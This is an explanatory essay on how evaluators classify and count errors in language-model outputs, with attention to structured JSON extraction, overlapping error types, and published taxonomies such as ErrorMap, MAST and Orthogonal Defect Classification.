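# Classifying and counting errors in language-model outputs when the error types overlap

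## What is being counted when a model's output is called wrong?

People who test language models usually start with a score, the percentage of outputs that are right. In error analysis, an evaluator then reads the wrong outputs, sorts them into types such as "left out a required item" or "made up a value", and counts each type. These counts should show how a model fails as well as how often, which helps a developer decide what to change and a buyer choose between two models with similar scores.

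Sorting errors is hard because one output can contain several faults, and a single fault can fit several types. It is also hard because evaluators use the word "error" for quite different things. These differences are easiest to see when a model fills in a form instead of writing free prose, as when a company uses one to turn invoices or medical records into database entries.

### A structured answer and its two checks

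Most such forms use JSON, a plain-text format for data. Bray, in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, defines a JSON object as an unordered collection of names, each paired with a value. Every value has a data type: it is a string (text in quotation marks), a number, a boolean (true or false), null, an ordered list, or a further object. Suppose a model receives the sentence "The Harbour Light, a novel by Ana Reyes, came out in 1987 and runs to 312 pages", with a request to record the book. A correct answer would be:

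```
{"title": "The Harbour Light", "author": "Ana Reyes",
 "year": 1987, "pages": 312}
```

Each named place that should hold a value is a field, so this answer has four.

A schema is the set of rules for the form. Here it might require all four fields, with strings in the first two and whole numbers in the others, and forbid any other field. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft of the standard for writing such rules, describes a schema as dividing all possible JSON documents into those inside a set and those outside it. The program that applies the schema, called a validator, may use only the schema and the document being checked. It cannot check the year against the sentence about the novel, so it would accept 1887 as well as 1987.

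To catch a wrong year, an evaluator needs a reference, an answer accepted as correct, to compare with the output field by field. Checking against the schema and checking against the reference can give very different results for the same model. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models passages of text, questions and schemas, and scored the replies both ways. On 5,000 text records, 99.97% of GPT-5.4's answers satisfied the schema, but only 48.6% matched the reference in every field.

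The reference answer can also be wrong. From five samples of 100 text records each, Singh and colleagues estimated that about 3% of their references still contained errors after people and a model had checked them (they corrected the ones they found). Their main metric requires an exact match, so it also counts some differences in wording as errors. For example, a model that gives a film director's nationality as "United States" gets no credit when the reference has "American".

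### One record, several totals

Now suppose the model returns this instead:

```
{"title": "The Harbour Light", "author": "Ana Reyes",
 "year": "1978", "publisher": "Northgate"}
```

The output transposes the digits of the year and puts the year in quotation marks, which makes it a string. It omits the page count and adds a publisher, although the schema has no publisher field and the source sentence doesn't mention one. How many errors does the output contain?

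| Unit | Total | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed outputs | 1 | the answer as a whole |
| Faulty fields | 3 | year, pages, publisher |
| Error instances | 4 | year has the wrong data type; year has the wrong value; pages is missing; publisher does not belong |
| Labels | 5 | one for each instance above, plus "value without support in the source" for publisher |

An error instance is one particular fault at one place in one output. The year contains two because "1978" is the wrong date and is also stored as text, and fixing either fault leaves the other. An error type is a category with a stated test, and a label records that something met the test. The publisher meets two tests, so there are more labels than instances. The table lists it as one fault because deleting the field fixes it, but another evaluator could reasonably count two, for a total of five instances. So even counting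 instances, the most fine-grained unit, requires a rule for separating one fault from the next.

Published scores also depend on whether fields or whole outputs are counted. On those 5,000 text records, an average of 82.5% of the values in a GPT-5.4 answer matched the reference exactly, but slightly more than half of the outputs were wrong when each was scored as a whole. Counting by field can also turn one mistake into several errors. Singh and colleagues identify items in a list by position, and one of their records asks for two film directors, each with a name and a nationality. A model that got everything right but listed the directors in the opposite order would have four wrong values.

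Software that reports errors automatically can also give different counts for the same data. In a post on how validators should report their findings, JSON Schema (2022), the project that maintains the schema language, describes one format that gives only pass or fail and another that lists every error. In one of its examples, a single value is too short and also has the wrong pattern, and the list shows two errors for it. In *Error Handling*, part of the documentation for Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, one faulty record raises a single exception that contains five errors, each with its own location and type. A developer checking a log would therefore count one or five, depending on whether they counted exceptions or the errors inside them.

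The count also depends on the validator's settings. A validator that applies the book schema strictly will report three errors in the faulty record: a string where a number belongs, a missing field and a forbidden one. If the schema doesn't forbid extra fields, the total falls to two. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, ran Pydantic in its default mode, which converts a string of digits to a number where it can and ignores extra fields. In that mode, Pydantic would report only the missing page count. None of these totals includes the wrong date, which no validator can detect.

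A validator can miss an error if its rules leave a gap. JSON Schema's *It all starts with applicability* describes a record in which an optional field has a misspelt name and a value of the wrong type. The record passes because the rule about the type applies only to the correctly spelt name. A validator can also count more errors than a reader would. If the model had written "page_count" instead of "pages", with the right number, a strict validator would have listed two errors (one field missing, one forbidden), where most readers would see one.

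### Symptom, mechanism and cause

For a developer who wants to restore the missing page count, the symptom is the absent field, which anyone can check. The mechanism is whatever went wrong while the model produced the answer. The model may have overlooked the clause "and runs to 312 pages", or picked up the number but failed to carry it into the answer. The cause is the reason this happened, and it may lie outside the model. The prompt might have used the phrase "publication details", which leaves it unclear whether length counts, so it needs clearer wording. Or the person who wrote the reference might have worked from a fuller text than the model received, in which case the model made no mistake and the test needs correcting.

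Verma reports a real case of this kind, in which a schema required identifiers to begin with a lower-case letter but the entity's name was a street address. The model returned "888_7th_avenue". The symptom is a value that breaks the pattern, and the mechanism looks like faithful copying. But several identifiers would have satisfied the pattern, and the task gave no rule for choosing among them. Engineers recognised long before language models that a specification can itself be at fault. In *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell define a service failure as occurring either because a system departs from its specification or because the specification describes the system's function inadequately.

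Evaluators can go badly wrong when they infer the mechanism behind an error from its symptom. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) tested twelve models on mathematical word problems in eleven languages and used another model to check the failures, mainly for what Beesetty calls "Compositional Collapse", in which a model notices a required part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. In one problem, a man's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", and the reference answer for the share of spotted puppies is 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations omitted "with spots". Without those words the arithmetic gives 11%, the answer in the Bengali outputs.

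The answer of 11% doesn't match the reference because of a translation error. The inspector nonetheless recorded Compositional Collapse in 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese outputs it judged on this problem and a close variant. Native speakers found it in 4 outputs in one round and 8 in the other. One noted, unprompted, that the model had treated the puppies as unspotted because nothing in the question mentioned spots. A reader of the inspector's totals would have concluded that the models reason carelessly in Bengali, but the likelier fix was to restore two words missing from the translated question.

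One way to avoid the confusion is to keep separate lists, as *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) does. It records a fault type, a symptom and a root cause for each of 385 faults in software for agents, systems in which a language model plans steps and uses tools. In that sample, 42% of the faults in executing an agent's steps surfaced as "runtime execution errors", and so did 36% of the faults in calling the model, so a developer who sees only the runtime error can't tell which of the two to look for. Shah and colleagues often had documentary evidence of the cause because they worked from bug reports and the accepted repairs, but an evaluator who has only a model's output usually has to guess.

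Lists of model errors tend to put all three on one level. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, had a language model diagnose roughly 7,000 failures from 83 models and group them into 17 categories. One category, "Missing Required Element", is a symptom, while another, "Specification Misinterpretation", is closer to a mechanism. If a model leaves out the page count because it misread the request, the error belongs under both. The two categories don't really compete, since the first describes what is missing and the second explains why.

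### Why one percentage is a poor guide to repairs

A validity rate, the percentage of outputs that satisfy the schema, reduces all of this to one number. In Verma's data, the failure rate was 13.6% for GPT-4o mini, 15.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 16.0% for GPT-4o, and the margins of error overlap. Two thirds of GPT-4o mini's failures were values that broke a required pattern. Nearly two thirds of Sonnet's were texts over a length limit. In almost three quarters of GPT-4o's, the model returned the schema itself instead of a filled-in answer. Each model had only 28 to 40 failures, so these proportions are imprecise, but the most common problem clearly differs between models.

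The remedy also depends on the type of failure. When Verma raised the length limits and ran Sonnet's stored outputs through the validator again, all 18 outputs that had failed on length passed. The same change would not help with a model that returns the schema. Accuracy against a reference also doesn't distinguish between types of error, since a transposed date, an omitted page count and a mistake in the reference all lower it.

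### Sorting errors into types

Two properties of a list of error types affect every count made with it. A list is exclusive when no error can belong to two of its types. "Year too early" and "year too late" are exclusive, because no date can be both. A list is exhaustive when every error belongs to at least one type. These two types are not exhaustive, because an output that gives no year fits neither.

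"Breaks the schema" and "differs from the reference", by contrast, are exhaustive if they are the only two checks, because anything counted as an error must have failed at least one. They aren't exclusive, because the missing page count fails both. Lists in actual use can fail to be exhaustive or exclusive. A list of unreadable outputs, missing fields, forbidden fields and wrong data types has no place for the transposed date. Singh and colleagues do have a type for wrong values, but they include missing required fields in "schema violations" and also list omitted fields as a separate type, so a single omission can count under both.

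The evaluator must also decide how many labels an output may have. In multi-label coding, an output receives every error type whose test it meets, so the faulty book record gets five. In single-label coding, each failed output receives exactly one type. The totals then add up to the number of failures, but the book record keeps only one of its five labels.

There is no standard rule for which label to keep. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ask for the first major error, reasoning that an early mistake tends to spoil what follows. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, has a model choose the most critical mistake in each wrong answer. Verma's program first checks for certain visible features of the text, in a fixed order, and if it finds none, it assigns the category with the most validator errors. An output with a small early slip and a large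 late one could get a different label under each rule.

Beesetty's study allows a rough estimate of how often the choice matters. The inspector first noted evidence for each category independently, and a program then kept the first match in a fixed order. Of 1,546 failures, 775 (about half) had evidence for more than one category, so their single label depended on the order in which the program checked the categories.

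## Why can no useful list of error types be both exclusive and exhaustive?

About half the failures in Beesetty's data fitted more than one category. For many tasks, no list that anyone would want to use can avoid such overlaps and still have a place for every error.

In one test from *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) hid some of the formulas and rule names in 300 logical proofs behind numbered masks and asked a model for a JSON object giving the content of each mask. They found no natural set of exclusive and exhaustive error types "that can be readily counted", so they counted types that are neither. These include masks the model left out, masks it invented, and formulas it put where only a rule name could go, all of which can occur in one reply.

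The words "natural" and "readily counted" are needed, because without them the conclusion would be false.

### A partition always exists

A partition is a division into classes that are both exclusive and exhaustive, and any set of yes/no tests produces one. For example, each output either passes or fails each of the five tests that the faulty book record met, so it has exactly one of 2^5 = 32 possible combinations of results. In general, *k* tests give 2^*k* combinations, though some may be impossible in practice.

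This partition is hard to use because the number of classes doubles with each new test. The 17 categories of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would give 131,072 combinations. Even if each of their roughly 7,000 failures had a different combination, about 95% of the classes would be empty. The classes also don't directly give the counts people want. A developer who wants to know how many outputs left out a field has to add up 16 of the 32 classes, which gives the same overlapping count that the partition was supposed to replace.

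At the other extreme, "right" and "wrong" form a partition with only two classes, but counting them only reproduces the accuracy score. Most tasks lack a partition between these extremes that is short enough to read and still shows a developer where to look.

Evaluators can also easily make a list nominally exhaustive by adding an "other" class. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of models compressed by storing their numbers less precisely, uses the label "Unclassifiable" this way. It excludes those outputs from its distributions, so its percentages cover only errors that fit a named type. An "other" class is useful if the evaluator reports its size, which measures how much the named types miss.

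### Why types overlap

The simplest reason is that an output can contain several faults. Evaluators can deal with this by classifying smaller units. In the proof test, they could classify each mask instead of the whole reply. A mask can be absent, filled with the wrong kind of thing, filled with the wrong value of the right kind, or correct, and it can't be two of these at once.

But with the smaller unit, some errors can't be assigned to any mask in the puzzle. An invented mask isn't one of them, and a reply that isn't valid JSON may have no readable masks. It can also be unclear which mask has the wrong value. A reply counts as correct only if its values together make a valid proof, so when two values conflict, changing either one might fix the proof.

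A single fault can also have several true descriptions. The categories in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* include "Shortcut Collapse", in which a model skips steps or makes an unjustified leap, and "Confidence Snowballing", in which one early error propagates. If an unjustified leap near the start of a solution makes every later step wrong, it fits both categories. Splitting the output into smaller pieces won't separate the two, because one describes the bad step and the other describes its consequences.

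Some error types can occur separately or together. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which concerns questions about scientific papers, separates incorrect answers from incomplete ones because an answer can be either without being the other. An answer can also be both, so an evaluator who wants one label per answer must either add a class for that case or ignore one of the problems.

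Overlap also arises when a list mixes levels, as when "Missing Required Element" appears alongside "Specification Misinterpretation". The problem is older than language models. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026), a survey of faults in databases, leaves out some types from earlier classifications. It omits "lexical errors" because they could belong to several of its categories, and the "atypical tuple", a record that looks unlike the others, because it is a sign that something may be wrong and not a particular error. Removing such types makes a list tidier, but it doesn't help much if the evaluator can see only that a record looks odd.

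One response is to accept the overlap. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, designed their types to overlap. They worked with small models that are now well behind the state of the art, put each trivia question to a model 30 times, and classified the question by the spread of answers:

- Consistently correct: at least half the answers are right.
- Consistently incorrect: at least half give the same wrong answer.
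- Two competing: a right and a wrong answer each appear at least five times, and their counts differ by at most five.
- Many answers: there are more than ten different answers.
- Refuses to answer: the model declines at least half the time.

One question was which letter appears in no US state's name. The model answered Q, which is correct, 15 times and X 15 times. Orgad and colleagues give this as an example of two competing answers, but it also fits the definitions of consistently correct and consistently incorrect.

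The overlap does little harm for the researchers' purpose, even though the labels sound contradictory. They wanted to know whether they could predict from a model's internal activity which pattern a question will produce, and they trained classifiers to tell each type from the rest. Allowing only one label per question would have removed genuine examples from some of the types. The list isn't exhaustive either. It covered 96% of one model's errors, but it is easy to construct a case it misses. For example, three wrong answers given 14, 8 and 8 times fit none of the five definitions.

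### Where published lists agree

If errors came in natural kinds, different researchers should arrive at similar lists. Huidrom and Belz (2022) surveyed schemes for annotating errors in automatically generated text and found little agreement on how many types to distinguish or how fine they should be. In 2023, they looked at content errors alone and found near-complete agreement only at the top level, where errors divide into omission, addition and substitution.

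The faulty book record shows why people agree on these three types and why they want more. The missing page count is an omission, the publisher is an addition and the wrong year is a substitution. Once an evaluator has matched the items in the output to those in the reference, the only possible content errors are missing, extra and different items, so this short list is both exclusive and exhaustive.

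However, the matching itself requires a decision, as the case of "page_count" and "pages" showed. The three types also carry little information. A year with two digits transposed and a year copied from a different book are both substitutions, although a developer would look for a different problem in each case. Storing the year as text is an error of form, which the list doesn't cover.

A coarse list can still support comparisons. In *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems*, Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi (2024) applied one taxonomy of content errors to 15 systems that turn structured data into sentences, from rule-based programs to language models. Annotators marked the words at fault, so each label has a definite place in the text. Finer lists are harder to reuse across tasks, because much of the useful detail is specific to each task.

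### Do new errors ever stop appearing?

Suppose the book schema gains a field for the ISBN, the number that identifies an edition. The last digit of an ISBN is a check on the others, so a model can now return a number that has the right length and format but is invalid because it fails this check. None of the earlier types describes this error precisely. Each new field, tool or rule can introduce new types of error, so a complete list may become incomplete.

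*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) argues that failures are unbounded across everything people might ask of language models, but few within a single deployment. It defines a deployment as a fixed combination of inputs, schemas, users, knowledge sources, acceptance criteria, policies and workflow length, over a set period. For example, reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction is a different deployment from reviewing contracts from several.

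There must be infinitely many kinds of failure if there is an endless sequence of failures in which each one escapes any finite set of fixes that handles all the earlier ones. If there were only finitely many kinds, every kind in the sequence would have appeared by some point, and the fixes for those kinds would handle every later failure, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof is valid, but its assumption already contains nearly all of the conclusion, and Arbuzov and colleagues call the result definitional. The proof doesn't show that real tasks produce such a sequence. It also concerns the worst case. Even if new failures never stopped appearing, they could make up a tiny fraction of all failures, and a fixed list would then still cover almost all the failures that occur.

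For a single deployment, they propose that the number of types discovered after *T* failures is at most

*A* + σ ln *T*,

up to a ceiling set by the deployment. Here *A* and σ are constants and ln is the natural logarithm. They suggest 1.85 as a cautious value for σ. If discovery keeps pace with this bound, finding five more types takes about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many.

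These numbers have a weak basis. The value of 1.85 comes from dividing 17, the number of categories Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found, by the logarithm of 10,000, the approximate number of failures. But the prompt that produced those categories capped their number, so the 17 partly reflects that instruction. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that category counts depend on who draws up the taxonomy, and that nobody has published a curve showing how the number of types discovered changes with the number of failures read, for any list of language-model errors. They also treat the ceiling as an assumption.

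Their other evidence includes an example of a list that is short because its types are uninformative. They cite a study of programming tasks in which two types, AssertionError and NameError, made up 86% of failures. These types are exclusive because a Python program normally stops at the first error it doesn't handle. But AssertionError, which accounts for 64% on its own, usually means only that the program ran and gave a wrong answer on a test, which many different mistakes can cause.

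A team with a stable task can probably write a list that covers most of its failures for a while.

The types on that list aren't required to be exclusive, but the formula for how much a set of fixes would cover assumes that each failure has only one type, because it lets the types' shares add up to 100%.

### What exclusive types make possible

Exclusive types are worth some effort. If every error has exactly one type, the counts add up to the number of errors, and a single chart can show each type's share. Labelling is also quicker, because the labeller chooses one type from a short list instead of applying every test. If the list stays fixed, readers can interpret a change in one type's share as a change in the mix of errors.

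In *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992) describe a well-developed scheme for classifying software defects, which they tried out on projects at IBM. The programmer who corrects a defect assigns it one of eight types according to what the correction involved. For example, a defect corrected by changing a few lines that set a value is an "assignment" defect, while a "function" defect affects a significant capability and should require a formal design change. Recording a defect took from under a minute to about four minutes.

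The mix of defect types should change predictably as a project advances. Function defects should turn up early, during design, and be rare by the final tests. In one component, they instead rose to almost half of all defects in the last period. Chillarege and colleagues take this as a reason to review the design again rather than test more intensively. They chose the component knowing that its development had gone badly, so the counts fit a known problem, which is easier than predicting an unknown one. Still, the total number of defects could not have pointed to the design, and a list of types that changed between phases would have hidden the trend.

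The scheme's types can be exclusive because the programmer classifies one defect at a time, after the repair, when they know what changed, and answers a single question about it. Chillarege and colleagues reject types such as "where injected", which require the programmer to guess the stage at which the mistake entered, because the answers are opinions. They record other information, such as the circumstances that brought the defect to light, as separate attributes, each with its own list. A defect can therefore have several labels, but only one from each list.

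The designers also wanted the types to cover every stage of development, but said no one could guarantee this in advance. Their first project used five types, and the list grew to eight as the scheme moved into large-scale production, which brought problems such as faults in packaging and in the timing of parallel processes. So even this carefully designed list was exhaustive only for the work its designers had seen.

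### Scoring a list of types

Exclusivity and exhaustiveness can also be matters of degree. Zou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Classification Taxonomy for Grammatical Errors*, propose four measures of a taxonomy and apply them to mistakes by learners of English:

- **Exclusivity.** A language model suggests up to *k* types for each error and states its confidence in each. If *n* types exceed a threshold of 0.7, the error scores 1 − (*n* − 1)/(*k* − 1), or 0 if no type exceeds it. The taxonomy's score is the average over all errors. With *k* = 5, an error with one confident label scores 1 and an error with two scores 0.75.
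- **Coverage.** This is the number of errors with a named type, as opposed to "Other", divided by the number of all errors.
- **Balance.** If *p*ᵢ is the share of type *i* and there are *m* types, balance is −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *m*. It is 1 when all types are equally common and 0 when every error has the same type.
- **Usability.** This has two parts: how well models assign the types, and how well human annotators agree, measured by kappa. For the models, Zou and colleagues use F1, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). *P* is the proportion of assigned labels that are right, and *R* is the proportion of correct labels that the model finds. Macro F1 averages the result over types, and micro F1 pools all the errors.

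The evaluation used 487 errors to score four taxonomies, by Politzer and Ramirez (1973), Tucker and colleagues (1974), Bryant and colleagues (2017), and Fei and colleagues (2023). The exclusivity and F1 scores are averages over four models.

| Taxonomy | Exclusivity | Coverage | Balance | Macro F1 | Micro F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politzer and Ramirez | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
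| Tucker and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Bryant and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Fei and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

The 1974 taxonomy is exhaustive only because it puts 84% of the errors under "Other". The two recent taxonomies do much better, but the 2023 one has the highest exclusivity while the 2017 one has the highest coverage. None is fully exclusive, and the overlap can't come from counting two mistakes together, because Zou and colleagues had first split sentences with several mistakes into cases with one mistake each.

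The exclusivity scores depend heavily on which model does the judging, so they should be read with some caution. The 1974 taxonomy scores 0.77 with Llama 3 8B and 0.10 with Mistral 7B. With GPT-4o alone, the 2017 taxonomy scores higher than the 2023 one, 0.92 to 0.88, which reverses the order of their averages. A model may assign high confidence to two types because their definitions overlap, or because it misinterprets them. An error scores 0 if the model doesn't assign high confidence to any type, although the reason may be that no type on the list fits.

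Balance is also a doubtful goal for counting a model's errors. If nine tenths of the errors really are missing fields, a good list should show that. A low balance score is only a reason to check whether the largest type could usefully be divided.

### When exclusivity is attainable

Extraction tasks might allow a list of error types that is both exclusive and exhaustive, since each field has an expected value. In *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*, Pelgrom and Grahn (2025) had the models GPT-4o and ARIA read 3,000 photographed or scanned Swedish receipts. They checked the date, total, tax, and merchant's name and organisation number against a reference, and sorted all 5,502 mistakes into three exclusive groups.

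| Group | Meaning | GPT-4o | ARIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | the model did not find the requested information | 138 | 4,124 |
| Presentation | it found the right information but reproduced it with a slip, such as a misspelling | 403 | 605 |
| Skewed training data | it gave a word or number that is not a misreading of the receipt and seems to come from its training | 103 | 129 |

The totals of 644 and 4,858 don't show how the profiles differ. Most of GPT-4o's mistakes were slips in copying, while ARIA mostly failed to find the information. Pelgrom and Grahn also computed how similar each answer was to the reference, based on the characters, their order and the length of the text. Every identification mistake fell below 60% similarity and every presentation mistake was at or above it. This cut-off separates the two groups automatically, but that is less surprising given that near-correctness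 is part of the definition of a presentation mistake. It doesn't isolate the third group, which has members on both sides.

They made the groups exclusive partly through how they counted errors. They counted by field and allowed only one label for each. They also removed every case in which the reference had no value, so an organisation number invented for a receipt without one never entered the data. The identification group is also broad. In 87% of its cases (3,579), ARIA left the field blank, and these cases can only belong in this group. In the rest, it returned something else, and a developer might want to count the two kinds separately. The third group's definition includes a claim about where the answer came from, but the annotators could see only the receipt and the answer.

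Error types are more reliably exclusive when the checks themselves prevent overlap. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025), a study of clinical notes, first searches each output for a structured object and then tries to parse what it finds. An output with no such object never reaches the parser, so it can't fail both steps. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) instead applies a fixed order of priority when several types of failure occur together, with gaps in subject knowledge first and faulty format last, so an output gets only one label even if it has several failures.

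For the book record, an evaluator with a schema and a reference can build a short partition by checking whether each required field is present and, if it is, whether its data type and value are right. The evaluator must first decide that "1987" and 1987 count as the same value. The possible faults are then missing, wrong type only, wrong value only, and both wrong. The year has the wrong type and the wrong value, and the page count is missing. Extra fields such as the publisher need a second list, and so do outputs that no program can read.

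This works because it combines only two tests, each with a definite answer, and both apply to the same small unit. It keeps working as long as the schema stays the same. If the evaluator adds a type such as "misread the request", which could explain any of the four faults, the types overlap again.

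## How do evaluators find and choose the categories worth counting?

The short list of field errors for the book record comes from the schema and the reference, so an evaluator can write it before running any model. Other lists come from reading failures. People can describe each failure in their own words and then group the descriptions, or a language model can do both. All these methods tend to produce more categories than needed, so the evaluator also has to decide which to keep.

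### Starting from the schema

An evaluator derives error types from a schema by turning each rule into a test. The list of required fields gives a test for missing fields, and the rule that a year must be a whole number gives a test for wrong data types. Comparing the output with the reference adds a test for wrong values. A program can apply all of these tests, and two evaluators who start from the same schema should arrive at nearly the same error types.

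The approach also works when programs pass each other data in an agreed format. *Maat* (2026) describes software that checks the messages language-model agents exchange against fixed rules. The paper matches several of these checks to failure types that people had found by reading records of agents. For example, a check that all required fields are filled corresponds to "information withholding". *Maat* presents this only as a conceptual match, and the fit is loose. An agent can fill every field and still leave out the fact that mattered, or leave a field empty because it never had the information.

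Checking outputs against a schema also finds only the errors that its rules cover. When GPT-4o returned the schema itself in Verma's tests, for example, a validator would typically have reported a set of missing fields, and someone would have had to read the output to see that the model had made a single mistake.

### Reading the failures first

Researchers who study interviews and documents have long used open coding. The reader starts without a fixed list of categories and labels each piece of text with a short description, called a code, of whatever seems to have gone wrong. The reader then groups the codes, a step known as axial coding.

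*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* describes the process in full. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers, and a fairly small open model answered them from the text of the papers. The scientists commented on every answer and reduced their comments to codes, while a specialist in language technology coded all 68 cases separately. Of the 49 different codes that resulted, 20 came from both sides, 15 only from the scientists, and 14 only from the specialist. The whole team then grouped the codes into seven categories over three two-hour meetings. The categories included incomplete answers and failures to combine sources.

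The specialist and the scientist sometimes saw different errors in the same answer. When asked how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into use, the model left out the main early test. The specialist recorded a lack of detail. The scientist, who knew the order of the tests, also recorded a chronological error.

The team dropped the code "misleading" because it describes an effect that many kinds of error can have on a reader, not a distinct type of error.

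Ten more scientists then judged answers about their own papers, first freely and then with a checklist based on the schema. All seven categories came up in the free comments, along with new subtypes such as invented equations. But only one scientist noticed fabricated citation details without the checklist, while eight found them with it. The checklist always came second, so some of that gain may come from rereading the answers. Still, few people check a citation unless something prompts them to, so open coding can miss errors that are easy to verify.

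Open coding takes much longer when the records of failures are long. MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy of 2025, covers systems of several language-model agents working on a task together. The traces used to build it, which record everything the agents write and do in one run, averaged more than 15,000 lines. Six annotators read traces from seven systems and identified 14 failure types in three groups: flaws in a system's design, poor coordination between agents, and weak checking of results. The labelled collection later grew to 1,642 traces.

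Categories change as annotators read more traces, so early labels go out of date. In *AgentRx* (2026), three annotators recorded each failure's position in the trace, a concrete description and a reason. They periodically merged related descriptions, froze the definitions once new traces stopped adding anything, then relabeled the earlier traces. Without relabeling, an error type defined halfway through would seem absent from the first half only because nobody had looked for it.

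Readers can also record problems with the list of categories. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) classifies faults in rubrics, the lists of criteria that graders apply to answers. From the second round on, its experts labelled rubrics with the current list of faults and noted where a definition was unclear, two labels overlapped or a distinction was missing.

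Evaluators rarely begin open coding without some categories or concepts in mind. The scientists who commented on the 68 answers began with two broad ideas, "errors of inclusion" and "errors of omission". In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), people and models shared the coding and started from a set of concepts taken from earlier research. Starting ideas like these help people who are new to the task, but they also influence what people notice.

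### Borrowing someone else's list

An evaluator can skip the reading and use MAST or another published list only if the new system can fail in the same ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep their own private records, while agents in the systems used to develop MAST shared a workspace. Three MAST types, including the loss of conversation history, don't arise in the private-records setting, and several types that do arise there, such as "undiscovered capability", have no MAST counterpart.

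*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly reports that its author's early list of failure types omitted those that dominated the project's traces, although published lists covered related types. The third revision came from reading those traces.

Some of MAST's developers now argue that every system needs its own list of failure types. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) had a model write a separate list for each of six domains. They measured the overlap between each pair of lists by dividing the number of types that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. The overlap averaged only 0.14, but rose to 0.50 when they compared broad families of failure instead. Part of the difference between lists could come from the model dividing up the same failures in different ways. Repeated runs on a single domain would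 show whether it does this.

A custom list can have little practical advantage over an existing one. In one experiment, a coding agent paused to check its work for known failure types. It solved 34 of 50 tasks using MAST as the checklist, 35 using a list made for that system, and 25 without the checks. Evaluators can reasonably start with an existing list if they read enough of their own system's failures to see what the list leaves out.

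### Giving the reading to a model

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues automated both the describing and the grouping. Their method, ErrorMap, works as follows:

1. A model receives a question, a wrong answer, any reference and, where possible, correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer requires and checks the wrong answer against each item, quoting the relevant passages. It then describes the first major error in a short phrase.
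2. A model reads a batch of these phrases, with their frequencies, and proposes categories with descriptions.
3. It revises the categories as it reads further batches, then reviews the final list for ambiguity.
4. A model assigns each phrase to the category that fits best. The process can then repeat within a category to produce subcategories.

Running it on about a tenth of the models' failures on 35 datasets produced ErrorAtlas, the list of 17 categories.

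The main benefit is that the categories come from what models did wrong rather than what the questions were meant to test. On three demanding tests of reasoning and knowledge, about 44% of the errors were things like omissions and miscounts, which had little to do with reasoning. "Missing Required Element" was the second most common category overall, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that earlier research had hardly discussed it.

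The method removes overlap by design because it records only the first major error. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues observed no overlaps among the finished categories, but the method can't measure how often two error types occur together. The later steps use the short phrases, not the outputs, so a poor phrase is hard to correct.

ErrorMap needs outputs that show some reasoning, so the researchers left out many tasks such as classification and entity extraction, where a model may return only a label or a name. These 17 categories may therefore not fit the failures of extraction systems well.

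Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reported that their list of error categories covered 95.2% of 7,049 errors. To test its robustness, they rebuilt the list twice, once with a larger sample and varied prompts and once with a smaller sample and a smaller model. They compared the versions by hand and found no significant gaps.

The third check, accuracy, gave a score of 92%. A second model received an error with its assigned category and one other category picked at random, and chose the better fit. Most random alternatives are easy to reject, so even a flawed method can score well. If ErrorMap had given every error its second-best category, the assigned category would lose only when the random alternative happened to be the best one, which is 1 time in 16, and the score would be 94%. The test can therefore rule out wild mistakes, but it can't show that the method distinguishes neighbouring categories,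 such as a missing element and a misread specification.

In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) compared a model's diagnoses with human ones. Their method also takes one issue from each output, the most important one, but it groups the issues one at a time. The model assigns each issue to an existing type or creates a new one, and updates the count. The types can therefore depend on the order of the issues, and the researchers averaged their grouping results over three random runs.

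They tested the diagnoses on 297 failures from 12 datasets. The strongest models, including GPT-4o, found the same issue as the human annotator in about two thirds of cases. These models are now well behind the state of the art, so current ones may do better. But the test was easier than real use, because the annotators had skipped any output with several issues.

Cemri and colleagues add a check before anyone uses a list of error types. Four models independently label the same new traces, and the list passes if their average kappa is at least 0.75 and it covers at least 70% of the failures. If it fails, the system merges overlapping types, adds missing ones or redraws their boundaries, then repeats the check. The researchers note that passing shows only that models can apply the list consistently, since four models can agree on a wrong label.

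To test correctness, they used 117 traces that human experts had already labelled. A panel of models using the automatically generated list agreed with the experts on broad failure areas at a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.52 when it used the 20 handwritten categories that came with the traces. Agreement with experts is better evidence for automation than agreement among models, but this result covers only broad areas, not individual error types.

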